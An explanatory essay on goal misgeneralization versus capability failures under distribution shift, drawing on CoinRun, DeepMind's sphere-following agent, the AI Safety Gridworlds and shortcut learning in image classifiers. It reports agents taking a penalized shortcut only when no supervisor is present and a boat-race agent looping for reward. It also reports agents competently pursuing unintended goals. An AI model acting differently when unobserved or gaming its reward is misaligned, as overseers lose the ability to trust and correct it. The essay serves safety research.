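# Why out-of-distribution research studied capability failures rather than competent pursuit of wrong goals

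## What is the difference between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal?

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well in situations that differ from those in its training. Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a probability distribution. When a system later encounters data or situations from a different distribution, a distribution shift has occurred, and the new material is out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, a shift occurs when an image classifier trained on daylight photographs is used on photographs taken at night. Such shifts are hard to avoid because in many applications developers cannot collect training data that match the conditions of use.

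Most of the research concerns supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labeled with the right answer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define success in that setting as good test performance on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, to maximize total reward. To generalize out of distribution, the agent must keep collecting high reward when its observations change or when the environment responds differently to its actions.

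The reward stands for the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted the system to achieve, as expressed in correct training feedback. An observer sees only the finished system's behaviour. The behavioural goal is the goal that best explains that behaviour, whether or not the system represents it internally. The two goals can differ because of proxies, which correlate with the intended goal in training but may stop doing so later. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so running to the right was a perfect proxy for getting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

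A system can do badly under distribution shift in two ways. In a capability failure, it no longer acts competently toward any goal. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. The slides from Langosco and colleagues' conference talk show an agent running past the coin in CoinRun alongside a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's visual input. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It scores 0 whether it dies at the first obstacle or dodges every obstacle but misses the coin, so the two failures can't be distinguished by score alone.

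### One agent, two failures

A game with penalties as well as rewards makes the contrast easier to see. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent at Google DeepMind to move through a simulated three-dimensional landscape and visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order. The order changes at random from episode to episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. It can find the order by trial and error or by watching a scripted "expert" bot that has been given the order. With *n* spheres there are (*n* − 1)! possible cyclic orders, and the game rewards two of them, one order and its reverse, so a random guess has a 2/(*n* − 1)! chance of being rewarded, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

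The agent always scores +1 for the first sphere it enters in an episode. After that, it scores +1 for each correct sphere, −1 for each wrong one, and 0 for re-entering the sphere it has just left. After a wrong sphere, the agent must continue as though that sphere were its first.

During training, the expert went round in a rewarded order and dropped out of view at unpredictable moments, so the agent had to learn to remember the route. It learned this well, and over 1,000 trials every correct cycle it completed ran in the direction the expert had shown. The skill also survived sizeable shifts. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier preprint from the same team, describes tests that added random noise to the bot's movements. The agent had never met such noise in training, yet it could still solve the task by following the bot when the noise reached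 50%.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind used this agent to show both failures. In one test, they flipped its observations vertically. The agent got stuck and usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, which is consistent with entering at most one sphere. In another test, they left the observations unchanged but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and collected a large negative reward.

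Suppose there are five spheres, A to E, the rewarded order is A-B-C-D-E, repeated, and the agent enters ten spheres. If it follows the expert, it scores +10. An anti-expert that repeats A-C-E-B-D never moves between neighbours in the rewarded cycle, so every entry after the first is wrong. An agent that follows it scores 1 − 9 = −8, while an agent that gets stuck scores 0 or 1. These scores are calculated from the rules of the game, not measured. The agent that follows the anti-expert has kept its skill, yet it scores far below the stuck agent, which has lost it, and it loses more points the faster it gets round the course.

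On the video page for *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues say that the agent following the anti-expert does far worse than a random policy. They also point out that the agent receives its own rewards as observations, so in principle it could easily have learned that it was visiting the wrong spheres. An agent pursuing the intended goal would have stopped following its partner after a few penalties and tried other orders. The goal "follow the partner" therefore explains the behaviour much better than the goal "visit the spheres in the right order".

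In training, those two goals had required almost the same actions. Bhoopchand and colleagues reported the problem themselves and found it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. In their own trials, a bot demonstrated an incorrect route, and the agent kept repeating it even after the bot was gone. Nobody had designed the environment to produce this result, so it is better evidence than a demonstration built for the purpose, though it still comes from one agent in one game.

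### Correct feedback, and no assumption about inner search

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, an error in the training objective that makes unwanted behaviour score well. Many authors call the resulting behaviour specification gaming. If the sphere game had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, following an anti-expert would have earned reward, and the error would have been in the reward. But the game penalized wrong spheres in both training and the test. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the crucial difference, because it shows that a system can come to pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the reward correctly.

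The boundary between faulty specification and goal misgeneralization is less clear than the sphere game suggests. DeepMind (2020) used "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that standard, a training environment with no unreliable partners is a faulty specification, and the sphere agent is another case of an old problem. Under the narrower definition used for goal misgeneralization, the feedback only has to be correct in the situations that training covered, as it was in the sphere game.

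When a model is trained on human feedback, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the wrong goal or was rewarded for the wrong behavior. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post by members of the same team, discusses InstructGPT, a language model whose developers used human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. The model would nonetheless give advice on how to rob a grocery store. This could be a competent system pursuing the wrong goal, but the raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, so such answers may well have earned high ratings. The model's developers guessed that the ratings would have varied between raters. The post proposes to settle such cases by asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization; if not, the reward was at fault. The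 post predicts that this question will become harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

Mesa-optimization is also distinct from goal misgeneralization. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 report by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and describes a learned system that itself searches for actions or plans that do well by an internal objective. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong internal objective could show goal misgeneralization, but the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* does not require a mesa-optimizer, because a behavioural goal describes what a system does without assuming how it does it.

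This is convenient for the sphere agent, because its failure can be classified without knowing whether "follow the partner" exists in its network as a goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues examined the network and found one artificial neuron that tracks whether the expert is present, and another that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of the reward. Neither finding reveals a search process or settles whether the network contains that goal.

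The definition also covers systems not trained to move about and collect rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask for the missing values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked at least one needless question, such as "What's 6?". It could still do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking a question before answering.

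The distinction also applies to an agent that never stops learning. In another example from the follow-up post, such an agent learned to chop down trees as fast as it could and drove them extinct, when sustainable felling was the better policy. Its experience up to any given point counts as the training data, and what it does next counts as the test.

### Robustness as two quantities

Robustness is usually treated as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its training distribution. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed splitting it into two axes, loosely labelled "capabilities" and "alignment". Mikulik developed the idea with Hubinger, Joar Skalse and Chris van Merwijk while they were working on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A system's capabilities are robust if it still acts competently in a new situation, and its alignment is robust if what it competently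 pursues still agrees with its training objective. A system that is robust in both respects does what its designers wanted. If its capabilities do not carry over, it breaks. If only its capabilities carry over, it competently achieves something else. Mikulik had mesa-optimizers in mind, but the distinction also applies to agents such as the sphere follower, which nobody has shown to perform an inner search.

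On a single scale, more robustness is always an improvement. On two it need not be. Extra capability in unfamiliar conditions is good only so far as alignment keeps pace with it, and Mikulik allowed that for some systems people might prefer complete confusion in a new situation to skilled pursuit of the wrong objective. (He also thought the competent failure generally the more dangerous one.)

The sphere experiments contain a small example of this. Bhoopchand and colleagues compared their agent with one trained by an earlier method, in which the expert never left during training. That agent could follow but not remember, so it could no longer solve the task once the expert disappeared. By any ordinary measure, the agent with memory is more robust. But after a bad demonstration, its memory allows it to continue on the wrong route alone, while the agent without memory would presumably stop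 losing points soon after the expert left. The researchers made the agent more capable without making it better at choosing whom to follow. They suggested training it with a mixture of partners, some noisy and some with different aims from its own, so that it might learn when to copy and when to explore by itself.

Some readers doubted that the two axes can be separated. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one asked for an example of a capability failure that could not equally well count as a failure of the objective. Another suggested robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In a new setting, the search may be too weak to find a good plan, so the robot scores badly on a reward that its designers wrote by hand. The same commenter granted that someone who watched the robot and assumed it planned perfectly would infer a different reward, so behaviour alone does not determine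 whether a failure is one of skill or goal. But the commenter argued that observers usually have other evidence. People can often tell whether someone else is failing through incompetence, and experimenters can retrain a model a little, or instruct it differently, and see what changes. This seems a fair answer for the sphere agent, where the rules of the game, the training history and the skill at following are all on record, but it is weaker for systems whose training nobody can reconstruct.

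Mikulik also gave a practical reason why researchers had used a single scale. It is easy to compare a system's scores inside and outside the training distribution, but in 2019, before formal definitions and tests had been developed, there was no obvious way to measure the two axes separately.

Langosco and colleagues wrote that earlier research had typically focused on capability failures, and that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. If they are right, one possible explanation is that the field mostly studied classification, where it may be impossible to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of competence. Another is that its benchmarks scored accuracy, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Wrong goals may also have been too hard to measure, or the systems of the time may have had too few robust skills to pursue a wrong goal competently.

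## What did research on distribution shift study after 2016?

The claim that earlier research focused on capability failures applies to AI safety researchers as well as the wider field. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. One of their five problems was how to keep a system working when its data change, and most of their examples are errors that the system does not detect. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy speech badly, yet often with high confidence. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a doctor to check. A safety check relies on a trained vision system to confirm that the route ahead is clear, and it fails silently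 when the images differ too much from the training data.

In another example, an agent controlling a power grid wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power, and overloads the grid by sending more. The agent still pursues the intended goal but acts on a false belief.

The cleaning robot example is harder to classify. The robot moves to an office, meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. If it mistakes the pet for a dirty rug, its object recognition has failed. But it might also recognize the pet as an animal and wash it thoroughly. Then it has kept its skills, and "wash whatever is dirty" explains its behaviour better than the goal its designers intended. Amodei and colleagues did not separate these two possibilities, and used the robot to illustrate rules of thumb that do not carry over to a new setting.

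They also stated the problem formally, with *p*₀ for the training distribution and *p*\* for the distribution the system meets later. A system "performs reasonably" on *p*\* if it often does well there and knows when it is doing badly. Most of the remedies they reviewed came from statistics. One of them assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs *x* become more or less common but the right output *y* for any given input stays the same:

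*p*₀(*y* | *x*) = *p*\*(*y* | *x*)

Developers can then weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that the weighted training set resembles the data in later use. Suppose that night photographs make up 10% of the training set and 50% of later use. Each night photograph counts five times, and each daylight photograph counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. The method works badly when the two distributions are far apart, because the weights vary too much. The assumption behind it also cannot be tested.

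Goal misgeneralization can satisfy this assumption. In CoinRun, the coin has the same value wherever it lies, and only the levels change. The formal framework therefore covers both kinds of failure without distinguishing them. Reweighting would not have helped the CoinRun agent, though, because its training included no levels with the coin elsewhere that could be given more weight.

Amodei and colleagues also discussed estimating a system's error rate from unlabeled data, training on several distributions at once, and having the system ask a human for help when it detects unfamiliar input. Asking for help could limit the damage from either kind of failure, since an agent that stops and asks does little harm whatever goal it has learned. But their proposed experiments mainly tested confidence. In one, researchers would train a speech system on a standard dataset and check whether it stayed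 well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, for example by being right about 70% of the time when it was 70% sure. In another, an agent would have to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly when it was unsure of the transcription. An agent could pass both tests and still have the wrong goal, because it can perceive everything correctly and still run past the coin.

### Lava that moves by one cell

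A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into small test environments. In each one, an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. It usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The environment for distribution shift is "lava world", where the agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. The bridge is always in the same place during training but is one cell higher or lower in the test.

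Leike and colleagues trained agents with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps. In the test environment, the agents scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average. An agent scores above zero if it reaches the goal in fewer than 50 steps and −100 if it stays stuck for the whole episode, so most attempts must have failed. The researchers called the behaviour erratic. For example, the agents would run straight at the lava or bump into the same wall for an entire episode.

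The training makes it unlikely that an agent running at the lava is heading competently for the place where the bridge used to be. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the CoinRun paper, gives the first condition for a competent failure as training varied enough to teach skills that survive a change. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single layout, because training on many would have made the test layout familiar. This kept the test demanding, but it also left the agents with few robust skills to apply to a wrong goal.

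*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) came closer to meeting this condition. It used a distribution of 5-by-5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal cell. The researchers recorded how many grids the agent solved and how many ended in lava, which they called a catastrophe. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure. They would therefore have put an agent that skilfully avoided the lava but went to the wrong cell in the same category as an agent that never moved.

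Researchers still describe shift in similar terms. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the gridworlds with language model agents and describes robustness to shift as maintaining performance when the environment changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the component that changes, such as the agent's starting position, the movement of obstacles, the rewards or the agent's observations. These categories are useful for classifying causes, but they don't separate the two kinds of failure, since an agent in a new starting position may either get stuck or walk efficiently to the wrong place.

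### Specification and robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also sorted safety problems into two groups. Each environment has a reward function *R*, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function *R*\*, which measures how well the agent does what the designers want. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Lava world is a robustness problem. One of the specification problems is a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The agent can collect these points by moving back and forth over a single tile, without ever completing a lap.

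This division is one possible explanation for the neglect of goal misgeneralization. Researchers interested in wrong goals studied specification problems, where the reward is at fault, and researchers interested in distribution shift studied agents that stopped working. Neither group would then have studied wrong goals that appear under shift when the reward is correct.

Leike and colleagues' definitions leave room for competent pursuit of a wrong goal. In CoinRun the reward matches what the designers want, so *R* = *R*\* and the agent that runs past the coin has a robustness problem. The trouble is more with their argument that any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent would probably collect more reward. A faulty reward function, by contrast, gives the agent no incentive to correct it. They concluded that specification problems should perhaps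 have a higher priority in safety research.

That argument works only if the agent pursues the reward. The sphere agent kept following the anti-expert even though it was penalized for doing so. More training would have penalized this further and might have corrected it, but nothing in the agent's behaviour suggests that it was seeking reward in a way that would lead it to correct itself. If goal misgeneralization is a robustness problem, some robustness problems are not self-correcting, and the case for giving them a lower priority is weaker.

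A third gridworld shows how the division could lead researchers away from the problem. Leike and colleagues introduced it with the worry that a capable agent might behave well in tests and then change its behaviour in deployment, which is close to a competent failure under shift. In the environment, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal when the supervisor is present and nothing when it is absent, although the designers want the agent never to take it. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. But they had met both situations in training, and the shortcut had no penalty in one of them. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a faulty reward, not of a shift between testing and deployment.

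The taxonomy spread beyond the gridworlds. In September 2018 DeepMind started a safety blog. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika's announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), quotes their view that these areas cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum" to categorize current and future work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in a brief on AI safety.

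The taxonomy can explain only part of the pattern. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had been studying dataset shift for years before anyone classed it as a robustness problem, and Leike and colleagues cited a 2009 book on the subject. The examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also predate the gridworlds. At most, the taxonomy reinforced an existing habit among safety researchers. A year later, Leike himself still described how an agent with a correct reward could appear to optimize something else.

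### A separate discussion of wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues trace earlier, informal discussion of the problem back at least to 2016 and to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI. These discussions often used human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people do not generally try to have as many as possible. They pursue food, friendship and love, which went along with reproductive success in their ancestors' environment. A taste for high-calorie food was useful there but now often leads to obesity. Most of this early discussion was about mesa-optimizers, which went by various names, including "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers".

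The idea then appeared in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for training agents from human feedback. A reward model learns from users what to achieve, and an agent learns how to achieve it by maximizing the reward that the model gives. Leike and colleagues claimed that one advantage of separating the two was that anyone who understands the reward function knows "what the agent is optimizing for".

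Later in the same paper they described an exception, the reward-result gap. Suppose an observer watches the trained agent and uses a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning to work out which reward function its behaviour seems to optimize. The gap is the difference between that function and the reward model. It can exist even when the reward model is correct, so the idea is very close to the distinction between a behavioural goal and an intended one.

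Most of the causes that Leike and colleagues listed are reasons why an agent learns badly. Rewards may be too sparse or of the wrong size, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little. They mentioned changes in the environment as one robustness problem among others. Their definition also doesn't distinguish between two failures that later writers separated, incompetence and skilful pursuit of something else. An agent that bumps into a wall all day is behaving perfectly according to a reward function that rewards touching the wall, so inverse reinforcement learning can find a gap in both cases.

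According to the revised paper by Langosco and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *2-D Robustness*, both from 2019, may have been the first to explicitly separate the two kinds of failure. Mikulik published *2-D Robustness* as a short forum note because, he explained, its two-axis framing "did not find a natural place in the report". In a 2020 forum post, Evan Hubinger used the term "objective robustness failure" for what is now called goal misgeneralization. Forum posts linking to Mikulik's note continued to appear until at least July 2022. These posts show that people were discussing the distinction on forums, but not whether academics were ignoring it.

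Forum writers had also proposed experiments. In 2019 Matthew Barnett described a maze with keys and chests in which an agent might learn to value the keys for their own sake, and Hubinger suggested another maze experiment. Koch and colleagues ran versions of both in 2021, along with an experiment in CoinRun, as part of AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects. Each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so the cost of computing is unlikely to explain the delay. Rohin Shah commented that he was glad the experiments had "finally been run".

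In the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) said they hoped to convince the wider machine-learning community, especially researchers on OOD robustness, that the problem existed. They added that it might already seem obvious to many readers of the forum. A paper on the results, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey), appeared the same year on the website of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The revised version adopted the term "goal misgeneralization", which Shah had proposed.

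This history is consistent with the idea that publication on forums delayed the distinction's arrival in academic research, but doesn't prove it. The forum discussion had no experiments until 2021 and relied heavily on the idea of mesa-optimizers, which did not describe any system that OOD researchers were working with. Either of these problems could have limited interest even if the same arguments had appeared at a conference in 2019.

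Citation records could help separate these explanations. If OOD researchers missed the distinction because it was discussed on forums, they should have begun citing it soon after it appeared in academic form. If they didn't, lack of interest or lack of suitable methods would be more likely. It would also be useful to count OOD researchers separately from people already worried about advanced AI. *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a document on research directions, cites Koch and colleagues for the concern that future policies might "competently misgeneralize". That is evidence of uptake, but the document's focus on large future risks makes it closer to the forum discussion than to ordinary work on robustness. Reviewers' comments on early submissions, or interviews with OOD researchers, would be more direct evidence of whether they had rejected the idea or never come across it.

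### Causal confusion

Mainstream researchers had meanwhile found a closely related problem. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied behavioural cloning, where a system learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observes. They gave the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from this light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on, and it drives badly on the road. An otherwise identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

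The distribution shifts even if the roads stay the same, because the expert's actions determine what happens next during training, while the network's own actions do so in use. The brake light was correlated with the need to brake as long as a competent human was driving. Once the network is in control, the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One set of imitators received the usual observations, and another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both sets predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations with almost no error. But the imitators with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never managed it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions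 better than the other imitators but earned less reward when they played.

The researchers found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving by Wang and colleagues. A network given the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when driving, it went about half as far as the other network and needed more than twice as many interventions.

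To address this, de Haan and colleagues considered every possible set of causes. If an observation has *n* variables, each one may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets. They trained one network to act under all of them by hiding a random selection of variables each time and telling the network which ones it could see. They then looked for the set of visible variables that worked best, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where different sets led to different actions, or by letting the network act with different sets and comparing the rewards. In the driving example, the network would do better with sets that exclude the brake light, so the search would favor those sets. The demonstrations alone could not have identified the right set, because a network that relied on the light fitted them just as well.

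As in goal misgeneralization, the training data here are correct, the system learns to rely on a proxy, and a later shift separates the proxy from what matters. But a car that waits for its own brake light before braking can no longer drive competently, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal still competently pursues the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues count something as a system's goal only if describing the system as pursuing it helps to predict what the system does. Here the simple rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the failure without any goal. By that standard, de Haan and colleagues mostly studied capability failures.

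Later work followed a similar pattern. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied imitators that rely on the expert's previous action, which the researchers considered a widespread form of causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people look to guide imitators towards the relevant parts of an image.

Some examples in this literature come closer to showing a wrong goal. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, describes a hypothetical robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If someone then moved the cup, the robot might reach smoothly and accurately for the empty place beside the bowl, and "go to the spot next to the bowl" would be a fair description of its goal.

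Causal confusion can also affect a learned reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study that trained a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of robot behaviours. In three robot tasks, the model picked up the wrong features as causes of reward, even when trained on many preferences. A capable agent trained on such a model could competently pursue the wrong goal. For the agent, this would be reward misspecification, because the reward it received was wrong, but the reward model's own error came from learning the wrong features from correct feedback. The study is the closest this line of research comes to goal misgeneralization, and it appeared at about the same time as the work by Langosco and Shah.

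Langosco and colleagues' description of earlier research is therefore broadly right about what researchers measured, but less accurate about the causes they investigated. It is based on a literature review, and the paper's main text doesn't count the publications on each kind of failure. Such a count would depend heavily on how it treated causal confusion. The driving network would be a capability failure if failures were classified by outcome, because it drives badly, but classifying them by cause would group it with the CoinRun agent, since both learned from correct feedback to rely on something that was only correlated with success.

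## Can a classifier have a goal apart from its accuracy?

The network that waited for its own brake light drove a car, so people could watch what it did. Much of the research on distribution shift instead concerns image classifiers, which only assign a label to each picture. The published version of the CoinRun paper by Koch and colleagues adds that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. If so, researchers who worked on classifiers could not have recognized goal misgeneralization in the systems they studied, and its absence from their work was not an oversight.

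### One score for two failures

Call the classifier *f*. It maps each input *x*, such as a photograph, to a label, and *y* is the correct label. In training, developers look for an *f* that makes few errors on examples from the training distribution *p*₀, and they check it on held-out examples from the same distribution. To see how it copes with a shift, they average its errors over another distribution, *p*\*:

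Err\*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *p*\*

The loss ℓ compares the classifier's label with the correct one. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected error is the share of inputs from *p*\* that the classifier gets wrong, so an accuracy of 60% means an expected error of 0.4.

The formula compares one classifier's outputs with one set of labels. It has no term for the rule the classifier follows or for how reliably the classifier follows it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe tests of this kind as the backbone of experiments on robust machine learning. They add that averaging can hide finer patterns in the errors.

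Total reward has the same limitation. In CoinRun, researchers could tell the two failures apart because they could watch the agent, and because designers in reinforcement learning specify the reward separately from how the environment responds to actions. For a classifier, the extra evidence can come from a second set of labels.

Suppose two classifiers have learned to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows always stood on grass and the camels on sand. The shifted test set contains 1,000 photographs, 600 with the animal on its usual background and 400 with it on the other animal's. The first classifier gets 60% of the photographs right and makes its errors at random, regardless of background. The second labels every photograph by its background, so it gets the 600 usual photographs right and the other 400 wrong, which is also an accuracy of 60%.

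We can also score both classifiers against the background, counting "cow" as the right answer for every photograph with grass. The second classifier matches all 1,000 background labels. The first matches them when it labels the animal correctly in a usual photograph (0.6 × 600 = 360) or incorrectly in an unusual one (0.4 × 400 = 160), for a total of 520.

| Expected number of matching labels | Errs at random | Labels by background |
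|---|---|---|
| Animal labels, all 1,000 photographs | 600 | 600 |
| Animal labels, 600 with the usual background | 360 | 600 |
| Animal labels, 400 with the wrong background | 240 | 0 |
| Background labels, all 1,000 photographs | 520 | 1,000 |

The background classifier still detects grass and sand as well as before, but its accuracy falls as the background misleads more often. If every animal stood on the wrong background, it would score 0%, while the other classifier would still score 60% and a coin toss about 50%. Similarly, the sphere agent did worse than a random policy because it reliably followed a guide that was consistently wrong.

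Matching a second set of labels doesn't show that a classifier has a goal if researchers chose those labels after the fact, because any classifier agrees perfectly with labels copied from its own output. Koch and colleagues address the same problem in agents by not accepting an objective as a goal if it simply marks whatever the policy does as correct. Researchers can take a similar precaution with a classifier by stating the rule in advance, in terms of what the pictures contain, and then testing whether the classifier follows it on new pictures.

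### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran a test of this kind on real networks in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are widely used to classify images. Geirhos and colleagues compared two views of how CNNs recognize objects. A common view was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The other was that they rely mainly on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or skin.

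Their first experiments were inconclusive. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep an object's shape but have little or no texture. The networks may have needed texture, or this may have been an ordinary capability failure, since the drawings looked very unlike the training photographs and CNNs tend to perform badly when images change that much.

The researchers therefore made images that looked more natural but in which shape and texture belonged to different categories. They combined photographs of objects on white backgrounds with close-ups of textures using style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The full set had 1,280 images, 80 for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The researchers left out of their analysis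 the 80 images in which shape and texture came from the same category.

They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, so each network could identify both the original cat and the patch of elephant skin when shown them separately.

Ten people classified the same images. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favored neither shape nor texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

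| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages cover only the answers that matched one of the two cues. Many images were hard to recognize, and both people and networks often gave answers that matched neither. The networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures may not describe current image models.

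If the strange images had merely confused a network, it would have chosen the shape category about as often as the texture category. AlexNet came close to this, but the other three networks chose texture far more often. ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat. "Label by texture" predicts its behaviour much better than "label at random" or "label by shape".

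Texture was also a good proxy in training. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so had no access to an object's overall shape. The correct label was among its five highest-ranked labels for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised this to 86.4%. A network could therefore do well on ImageNet while learning little about shape, much as the CoinRun agent could do well without learning about coins.

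In a control experiment with people, the researchers told one group of ten to ignore the textures, and these participants answered almost exactly as people had under neutral instructions. They told another group to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, but those participants still gave many answers by shape, apparently because they found shapes so hard to disregard. The researchers know that this group was trying to answer by texture and lacked the skill, because they gave the instructions. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the group was trying to label by shape. The networks received no instructions, so researchers have little evidence about them beyond their answers.

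### Many rules that fit the same data

Two years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that in many known failures of neural networks, the network has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and standard tests but fails when conditions change. They illustrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

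The network could classify these pictures perfectly by at least three rules: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or the object's location. Testing it on held-out pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. When the researchers tested it on pictures in which location no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that it had learned the location rule.

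If the objects can appear anywhere, a classifier that always goes by location will be right about half the time, the same score as random guessing, even though it isn't guessing at random. If the stars and moons swapped places, it would be wrong every time.

Geirhos and colleagues also sorted decision rules by how far they generalize. Some rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on those examples too but fail under a distribution shift, while the intended rule still works. The researchers described the failure of shortcuts as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". They pointed out that networks can generalize very far in ways nobody wanted, for example by confidently labeling an abstract pattern as a guitar.

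This is close to the definition of goal misgeneralization and came from researchers who worked mainly on image classification. The paper appeared in April 2020, before Koch and colleagues ran their experiments. So working on classifiers did not prevent researchers from noticing that a system can generalize well in the wrong direction.

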